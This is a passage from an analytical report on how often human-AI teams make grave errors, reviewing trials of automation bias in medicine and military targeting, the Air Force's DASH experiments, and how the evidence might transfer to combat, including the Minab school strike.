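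Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed-advice group. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

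Experience protects somewhat against wrong advice, but not enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When the suggestions were wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which may have encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

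Planted errors, assigned at random, are good for measuring how people respond to bad advice. But trials that use them can't show how much harm an AI does in practice, because that also depends on how often it makes such mistakes. In Qazi's trial, half of the recommendations given to doctors in the flawed-advice group were wrong. If serious errors affected 5% of cases instead, a loss of 28 points in each would lower the average score by only 1.4 points.

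The trial also can't show whether doctors would have done better without AI, because everyone had access to it. Doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with perfect advice, but the good advice they received in the other three cases may still have helped them.

Doctors may become more wary when an AI errs often, as the crews in the drone trial would. A trial with many AI errors could therefore overestimate the average harm from an AI while underestimating how often people would accept a rare mistake.

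Doctors also defer to bad advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Removing the AI would therefore not protect a doctor who then relied on a mistaken colleague.

### A warning that helped

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to limit the damage. The researchers gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. Each accuracy rating was the average of ratings from three language models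 from different developers.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without them (interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the 14-point loss in the earlier trial, but the trials used different models and doctors, so the warnings did not necessarily remove half the loss.

The trial combined a general warning with a rating for each case, so it can't show which one helped. Beyond a reminder to be careful, the ratings gave doctors information from three other AI systems about which recommendations to doubt. If those systems had made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could have made the doctors more confident in a wrong answer. Planted errors partly avoid this problem, because the other systems have no particular reason to make them.

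### Severe harm in real clinics

The most direct evidence about severe harm comes from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, a private company. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and rarely have a senior doctor to consult. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians had asked GPT-4o for advice.

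The reviewers judged that in 137 consultations, or 9%, the notes clinicians wrote before seeing the advice carried a severe or life-threatening risk. This is a rare estimate of how often people working alone make potentially grave errors. The rate may not hold for all of the clinics' patients, since clinicians chose when to ask for help.

GPT-4o gave potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (8%), and the reviewers considered the safety concern major in 37 of them. Clinicians at least partly followed this advice in 67 of the 115 (58%), though follow-up found no patient harmed by it. The clinicians' own notes contained a safety concern in 547 consultations, and the AI's advice led them to remove or reduce a risk in 118 of these (22%). The 67 and 118 consultations both include minor and severe risks, so subtracting one number from the other would not show how much harm the AI prevented.

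Penda later adopted a version that automatically checks the clinician's work and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red light requires a review. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes a study of this version that covered 39,849 visits and linked the tool to better notes and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI funded the study, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*.

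Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients did better with the AI, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed patients from both groups for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other.

In these raw figures, treatment failed slightly more often with AI, but some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish that AI reduces treatment failures,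 but its results suggest that a large increase is unlikely.

The study was much too small to show whether AI affected the risk of death or hospitalization. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went to the hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, so the AI seems to have improved decisions without a measurable effect on patients. One reason may be that many patients recover whatever the clinician does. Another is that clinicians often disregarded good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's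 response was justified in only 284 cases. Because so little of the advice was unsafe, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to follow good advice. Excessive trust in the AI, the danger in Qazi's trials, was probably a smaller problem in these clinics than too little trust.

### Skills that fade

People who work with AI for months may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks possible adenomas on the screen helps doctors find them while it is running. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

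Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors who had such software performed without it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, some in the three months before the software arrived and the rest in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6.0 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so something else may have caused the drop. For example, patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. Sánchez found no other study that directly measured this kind of decline, and treats this result as an early signal. Even if the software caused the drop, the study can't show whether it would persist or whether practice without AI would reverse it. The study also measured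 how often doctors found adenomas, not how many patients later developed cancer.

### Which workflows reduce grave errors

None of these trials showed fewer deaths or severe injuries. MASAI came closest by finding more cancers without raising false alarms or workload, but its effect on interval cancers remains uncertain. Giving doctors a chatbot and letting them decide how to use it did not clearly improve diagnosis. Having doctors compare their analysis with the AI's in a structured way reduced very poor answers in written cases. Automatic alerts in Kenya improved decisions but were not proven to benefit patients.

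Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can easily check its output. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. The results from mammography and colonoscopy fit this idea, but nobody has tested it directly. Checking marked spots also doesn't reveal what the software overlooked, and readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked.

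Another workflow keeps the AI from influencing the first human decision. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if both radiologists had cleared it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The AI could add a suspicious case to the discussion but could not lead a radiologist to overlook one during the first reading. However, two people still have to read every mammogram, so this arrangement does not reduce the reading workload as MASAI did.

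Medicine also has a machine that makes screening decisions alone. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez describes, this system for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. It met the US regulator's targets, but the trial didn't compare it with doctors, so the results don't show which would make fewer mistakes.

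Keeping a person in charge does not ensure that anyone notices a poor system. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning program before anyone evaluated it independently. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not calculate either figure. Researchers found both by examining 38,455 hospital stays.

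## What military experiments show

In four recent experiments, people judged whether a person, building or aircraft was hostile while a machine, or researchers imitating one, advised them. In all four, about half of the advice was wrong. The experiments therefore show how people respond to bad software, but not how well they would perform with software good enough to use. The US Air Force has tested working software on planning problems, but the error rates it has announced are for the software alone and people alone, so they don't show whether people make fewer errors when they use the software.

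### Labels on a gunner's screen

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the labels that software adds to a video, such as "rifle" or "camera", change decisions to fire. In the experiment, 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy each played a gunner who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter and had to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The rules allowed cadets to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned them that civilians in the area also carried weapons.

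Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In six of them, someone in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other six, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. The correct response was to shoot if the person had a weapon and to hold fire if not. About a third of the clips had correct labels, a third incorrect labels and a third none. The researchers made the labels themselves, imitating a commercial product called Athena AI.

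The first 54 cadets saw clear video, and the labels seemed to make no difference. The researchers suspected that the objects were too easy to see, so they showed darker, blurrier versions to another 27 cadets.

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Incorrect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The paper gives these as results for the rifle and camera clips alone, but they match its averages for all the clips.) With blurred video, cadets did best when the labels were wrong, probably by chance. The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round.

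The cadets seemed to trust their own eyes enough to ignore the software. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that this challenges both sides of the debate. Optimists expect such software to prevent mistakes and pessimists expect soldiers to trust it too much, but both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it. The researchers add that it would be hasty to expect soldiers to do the same on a real battlefield.

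The study was also too small to rule out large effects. Its statistical model measures effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For the blurred rifle and camera clips, the model's coefficients are 0.14 for a correct label and −0.55 for no label, so the estimated benefit of a correct label is 0.14 − (−0.55) = 0.69. The standard errors of those coefficients are 0.30 and 0.31. The effects of the three label conditions must sum to zero, so an overestimate of one tends to come with an underestimate of another, which makes the difference between them less certain. If each condition appeared equally often, its standard error is about:

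√(0.30² + 0.31² + 0.30 × 0.31) ≈ 0.53

The 95% confidence interval is then 0.69 ± 1.96 × 0.53, or −0.35 to 1.73. The same calculation for each set of clips, converted into percentage points of accuracy, gives these results:

| Clips | Estimated change with a correct label instead of none | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | −2 points | −11 to +8 |
| Gun or phone, clear | +2 points | −5 to +5 |
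| Rifle or camera, blurred | +9 points | −5 to +24 |
| Gun or phone, blurred | −4 points | −21 to +3 |

With blurred video, the study could have missed a rise in accuracy of more than 20 percentage points from correct labels for one pair of objects, or a drop of about 20 points for the other. It can rule out a change of much more than five points only for the gun and phone in clear video, where cadets were right about 95% of the time anyway.

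The labels were wrong half the time, so even a much larger study with them would provide little evidence about good software. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. That was sensible, but they might have used labels that were nearly always right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80% reliable in future experiments. They also note that 20 seconds gave cadets plenty of time to look for themselves, and that people in a hurry might rely on labels more.

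The cadets' own mistakes are the most worrying result. According to the model, they fired on the person with the camera in about 71% of the clear clips and 86% of the blurred ones. The camera had an unusual shape, chosen because soldiers often come across unfamiliar objects. Cadets almost always said they had made the right decision, even when they had just shot an unarmed person.

The cadets were too quick to shoot, at least when the object was strange, although the researchers conclude that they were reluctant. The researchers report that decisions were correct 96% of the time when cadets should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired. But those percentages fit the rest of the data only if they mean that 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of decisions to fire were correct. On that reading, 31% of the shots in clear video, and 37% in blurred video, were at unarmed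 people. Cadets fired on roughly 40% of the unarmed people they saw in clear video and half of those in blurred video, but failed to fire on at most about 10% of the armed ones.

A correct label on that camera might have prevented many of these false engagements. The published model can't show whether it did, because it combines false engagements and missed threats into one measure of accuracy.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

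Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied a simpler decision with many more people in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's by comparing features such as the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

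In most test rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was right. In the remaining rounds, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

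People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they changed depended on how much they knew about AI:

| Knowledge and experience of AI | Estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, at the peak | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a curve of automation bias, in which people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and experts come closest to the right balance. But the 25% who changed their answers include people who corrected an error as well as people who made a new one, so the curve shows how readily each group listens to AI without showing whether any group listens too much.

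Participants also had good reason to take the advice. They averaged 53% correct over the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50%. Someone who can barely do a task should usually accept help from an adviser with extensive training, and nobody told the participants that the advice was wrong half the time.

The paper's appendix does look at accuracy. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% for those who knew least about AI to nearly 70% for those who knew most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow it. However, the measure counts only answers that people changed, so it leaves out cases where someone kept a wrong answer after receiving the right one.

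### The same test at West Point

In May 2025 Horowitz and Kahn repeated the experiment with future army officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
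| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice (easier rounds) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Counted as refusing right AI advice (easier rounds) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, because in some of the harder ones nobody could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

Cadets followed the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the comparison group did. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the comparison group 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). They think the cadets' training, which includes courses on using AI, may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

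Skill is another possible explanation. A cadet who can see that the aircraft is friendly has less reason to believe an AI that calls it an enemy, whatever the cadet has learned about AI. The researchers adjusted for scores in the five practice rounds, but those measure skill only roughly. The comparison group also took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. Fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets took part, so the volunteers may have been unusually interested in the subject.

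The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it wasn't. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Paying attention to testing is a good habit in practice, but in this experiment the two advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were relying on a false description. An army would face the same problem if a supplier exaggerated its test results.

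The finding that both groups refused correct advice about 45% of the time is probably misleading as evidence of algorithm aversion, because the results seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds, and the results cover 516. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as refusing good advice. Since cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, most of the apparent refusals may be of this kind.

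Neither paper compares people's accuracy with and without the advice. The researchers recorded each participant's first and final answers, so their data could allow that comparison. But they made half of the advice wrong, so the result would apply only to teams using an AI too unreliable for any army to buy.

### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) has the most alarming figures. It describes two experiments, one in a laboratory with 135 people, mainly undergraduates, and one online with 423 American adults. Participants imagined that they controlled an armed drone. They saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember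 which symbol it had carried.

After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them. It said it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction a drone strike causes. Participants never learned whether they had been right.

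| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct final answers when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The fall of about 20 points applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept their first answers about 98% of the time, so their accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

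The robot's appearance made little difference. People deferred to a robot on a screen about as much as to a life-sized one in the room. Online, a talking humanoid changed people's minds in 68% of disagreements, compared with 65% for a plain machine that displayed its opinion in a text box. Participants were less willing to reverse their judgment when they had identified a target as civilian than when they had identified it as an enemy. This would have prevented some false engagements, but the researchers report accuracy for both kinds of target together.

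Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. However, the same tendency would help people if the AI were reliable. Suppose people are right in 72 of 100 cases and switch to the machine's answer in 58% of disagreements, whether or not it is correct. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated to the machine's. The outcome then depends on how good the machine is:

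| Per 100 decisions | Random machine (50% right) | Good machine (95% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, machine wrong | 36 | 3.6 |
| Person wrong, machine right | 14 | 26.6 |
| Right answers that the person gives up | 21 | 2 |
| Wrong answers that the person corrects | 8 | 15 |
| Correct final answers | 59 | 85 |

The same people, behaving the same way, lose 13 correct answers with the random machine and gain 13 with the good one. They would still be trusting the good machine too little, because they would be right 95 times if they always followed it. An experiment with random advice can therefore measure how often people defer to a machine, but not whether deferring to a system that works would help or harm them.

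If real users found out how their decisions turned out, they would probably come to trust the good machine more and the random one less. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left out feedback because people who order strikes often don't know at the time whether they were right. Their result is therefore a useful warning about a system that starts to fail without its users noticing. They also say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats, and that later studies should include soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

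The Australian cadets also received advice that was wrong half the time, but it had no clear effect on them. One likely reason is that they could keep looking at the person on the screen, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. Confidence also mattered in the laboratory, where people who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence in that answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The risk of following bad advice is probably greatest when people can't check it, which is also when good advice would be most useful.

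### Air Force trials with working software

In a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), the US Air Force has tested software designed to give correct answers. The users are military personnel who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle. In each two-week round, companies and the Air Force's own programmers build tools for one part of that job.

In the first round, in April 2025, crews chose what to do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it. They worked through one scenario without help, then similar scenarios with the new tools. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* quotes the colonel in charge, Christopher Cannon, as saying that the teams' average decision time fell sevenfold. Because every crew worked without the tools first, practice may explain some of the speedup, but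 probably not most of it, given its size. The tools also produced three times as many valid solutions. Cannon added that "machine answer errors were on par with human error". He was describing the software's answers before anyone accepted or rejected them, so this is not an error rate for the teams.

In the second round, software recommended which weapon to use against an already identified target. It took less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people, according to Henley in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. Henley presents this as an advantage for commanders, but somebody has to choose among the options. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised this above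 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of every 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and users would have to avoid them. The final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality, but the accuracy figures Henley reports are for the software, not for crews using it.

The third round, in September 2025, produced the most impressive result. Software and personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom wrote whole plans, such as a route for a bomber with the refueling, jamming and surveillance to support it. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

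In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained why the comparison needs care. The organizers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Most participants had experience only of air operations, and one had two years' training and no knowledge of electronic warfare. The organizers deliberately put them under stress and gave them an hour to use about 20 pages of new information. Participants also worked with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. The 48% figure therefore doesn't show how often they make bad plans in their ordinary work, though it may be a better guide to how they would cope with a surprise.

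The software received the same problems and documents, but in a different form. The company behind the best tool had standardized the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% figure therefore depends on careful human preparation. In a war, somebody would have to repeat some of that work whenever the information changed.

The Air Force also picked out the best of seven developer teams' tools after seeing the results. Suppose that each tool produced valid plans 90% of the time and that the Air Force judged 30 plans from each. The highest score would average about 97% through luck alone. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but an army that bought the winning tool should expect it to do somewhat worse the next time. The average score of all seven would be a better guide for an army that had to choose a supplier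 before the test.

These two percentages compare the machine alone with the human alone. A lieutenant who took part told the Air Force that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which implies that people would revise them. Revision might remove the remaining errors or add new ones. Crews with the best tool would produce valid plans more than 48% but less than 97% of the time if they followed the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found in civilian experiments.

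The Air Force's single figure for validity also doesn't separate critical mistakes from less serious ones. A plan might be invalid because an aircraft would run out of fuel, which someone would probably notice before takeoff, or because it would send a missile into an apartment building. Writing a plan is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to develop one that crews can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use.

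The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with a larger experiment that used several tools together, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions. In another round in July, a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes data on the participants' workload, which the researchers took as evidence that people in both services face similar problems. An overloaded crew may stop checking the software's advice, but a crew can also feel less burdened because it has stopped checking.

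### Which comparisons each experiment made

None of these experiments reported error rates for people alone, a working machine alone and the two together.

| Experiment | Human alone | Machine alone | Human-machine team | Critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, clips without labels | No, researchers made half the labels wrong | Yes, with imitation labels | Simulated shootings of unarmed people, but no separate estimate of how labels affected them |
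| Horowitz and Kahn | First answers recorded | No, researchers made half the advice wrong | Final answers recorded, but the main results are about changed answers | No, participants identified aircraft but did not decide whether to fire |
| Kahn and colleagues | First answers recorded | No, researchers made half the advice wrong | Yes, how often cadets followed wrong advice | No, participants identified aircraft but did not decide whether to fire |
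| Holbrook and colleagues | Yes, first answers | No, the robot's opinions were random | Yes, final answers | Simulated strikes, with one accuracy figure for enemies and civilians together |
| DASH, first round | Yes | Yes, errors similar to people's | Speed reported, but no error rate | No |
| DASH, second round | Yes | Yes, accuracy similar to people's | Tested, but no error rate reported | No |
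| DASH, third round | Yes, 48% of plans valid | Yes, 97% for the best tool | No error rate reported | No, only whether plans were valid |

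## Whether the evidence carries over to combat

Results from roads, clinics and laboratories predict errors in war only if four rates stay roughly the same: how often the machine is wrong, how often people accept its wrong advice, how often they override its right advice, and how often people working alone make mistakes. Combat could change all four. But a condition that makes war harder for everyone changes the comparison between human-machine teams and humans alone only if it hurts one more than the other.

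### An enemy who adapts

An army that knows its enemy uses targeting software has good reason to try to fool it, whereas other drivers rarely try to fool a robotaxi. The United States gave Ukraine a basic version of Maven, its main AI targeting program, after Russia invaded in 2022. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the results were mixed and that decoys, snow and dense foliage are known to hinder the software.

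Decoys fool people too, but crews differ, so a disguise that works on one may fail on the next. Every copy of a program has the same weaknesses, so an enemy who finds a trick that works can keep using it until the developers respond. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, adds that an enemy could also corrupt the data from which the software learns. Deception therefore probably hurts the team more than the human alone, mainly by causing missed threats and wasting missiles on dummies. This conclusion is inferred from how the software works, because the experiments on identifying targets gave people bad advice but had no opponent trying to fool the machine.

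### Conditions unlike the training data

Software can also fail in a new place without enemy interference. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "brittleness" for a rapid loss of accuracy in settings that differ from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. For example, a model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert.

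*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven was right about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. These figures compare Maven alone with analysts alone, so they don't show how accurate analysts were when they used Maven. The software has also had more than two years to improve since then.

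The earlier worked example shows what brittleness could do to a team. There, the software lowered people's error rate by 4.15 points in familiar cases but raised it by 17.5 points in unfamiliar ones, which were only 1% of the total. If s is the share of unfamiliar cases, the benefit disappears when:

4.15 × (1 − s) = 17.5 × s

This gives s ≈ 19%. If a mistake in an unfamiliar case does five times as much harm as one in a familiar case, the benefit disappears when s reaches about 4.5%. An army that trained its software in one region and then fought in another could easily exceed that level.

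Some evidence of this pattern comes from medicine, where British screening readers found far fewer of the cancers an AI had missed when they used the AI than when they worked without it. But unfamiliar conditions can worsen people's performance more than software's. In the third round of the US Air Force's DASH trials, people facing problems outside their training did far worse than the best tool, though its developers had first prepared the data for it. Unfamiliar conditions probably worsen the team's performance unless someone has prepared the software for them, in which case they may improve it.

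### Not knowing who was hit

People who order an air strike may never learn who was in the building, whereas a driver knows at once when the car hits something. People working alone lack this feedback in combat too, but a human-machine team also needs it to learn when to trust the machine. Many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting their labels once they noticed a mistake, while Holbrook's participants got no feedback and kept deferring to a robot whose advice was random.

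Developers also need feedback to fix faults. Waymo could recall its cars because people saw them pass stopped school buses, but a fault in targeting software may leave no witness to report it. Weak feedback therefore probably hurts human-machine teams more than humans alone, though nobody has tested this by giving feedback to some crews and withholding it from others.

The problem is worse when the ground truth is disputed. If software has copied analysts' mistakes, a test that relies on the same analysts will make the team look better than it is. These mistakes make the team worse than people alone only if people without the software would have avoided them.

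### Time pressure

Commanders praise AI mainly for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that people make the final decisions but that AI can do work in seconds that used to take hours or days (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

When a missile is about to land, people alone may not have time to respond, so software probably helps, as Patriot's did in 2003. But when the target is a building that analysts have had on file for years, software that prepares the attack in a tenth of the time lets staff spend the rest either checking the target or preparing nine more attacks. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, thinks they have used the time to prepare more attacks. He told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence and that "mistakes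 will be made".

The experiments don't show whether hurried people check less, and the Australian cadets had plenty of time to look for themselves. Time pressure could lead people to check less or more, depending on the task and on what commanders do with the time they save.

### What commanders reward

Researchers running a trial want to find mistakes, but commanders at war may care more about how many targets they hit. Feldstein says militaries use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, whose studies of civilian harm supplied much of the evidence on human error, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to protect civilians, "so they don't get them".

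Looking for mistakes can also be risky. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the finding angered the White House and that the agency's director later lost his job.

These incentives also distort decisions that people make alone. They probably do more damage when people use software, because it lets a command that wants more targets find many more. But a command that wants fewer mistakes could use the same software to check each target more thoroughly. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell after the international force made reducing it a priority in 2009. The evidence that incentives have hurt human-machine teams comes from interviews about one war, so it doesn't show how large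 the effect is.

### More attacks, more mistakes

Even if a team makes fewer mistakes per decision, it may do more harm in total:

total harm = number of attacks × error rate × average harm per error

Suppose people alone carry out 1,000 attacks, of which 4% hit the wrong target. Software then lets the same staff carry out 3,000.

| | Attacks | Error rate | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without software | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
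| With software, targets equally well understood | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| With software, extra targets less well understood | 1,000 + 2,000 | 2% and 5% | 120 |

In the second row, mistaken attacks rise by half even though the error rate halves. The software would have to cut the error rate by two-thirds to keep mistaken attacks at 40.

The third row assumes that the army starts with the targets it understands best. The software halves the error rate for the first 1,000, but the army knows less about the other 2,000, which people alone would not have reached, and mistaken attacks triple overall. A trial limited to the kind of target the army attacked before it had the software would show the error rate halving but not the increase in mistakes.

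Staff numbers once limited how many targets an army could prepare. Airwars reports that Vice Admiral Whitworth, who led the agency that took over Maven, said 20 people using Maven and related software had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 strikes on the wrong target in that month.

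Extra attacks may also save lives, by stopping enemy fire or ending a war sooner. A fair count would weigh those lives against the extra mistakes. In Iran, the early pace of strikes did not end the war quickly. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and the fighting was still going on in late November. But we can't tell from one war what would have happened with fewer strikes.

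The volume effect explains part of the disagreement over military AI, because the two sides compare different things. Supporters usually compare errors per decision between a machine alone and a human alone. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says, for example, that driverless cars have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, though he also warns that automation could make deadly errors at scale. Critics such as Feldstein look at what human-machine teams do over a whole campaign, but have no estimate of what people alone would have done in the same war. Both sides could be right if the software makes each attack less likely to be a mistake but the campaign still kills more civilians.

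### Maven and the school in Minab

On the first day of the war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, Iranian state media had earlier reported 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported at least 175.

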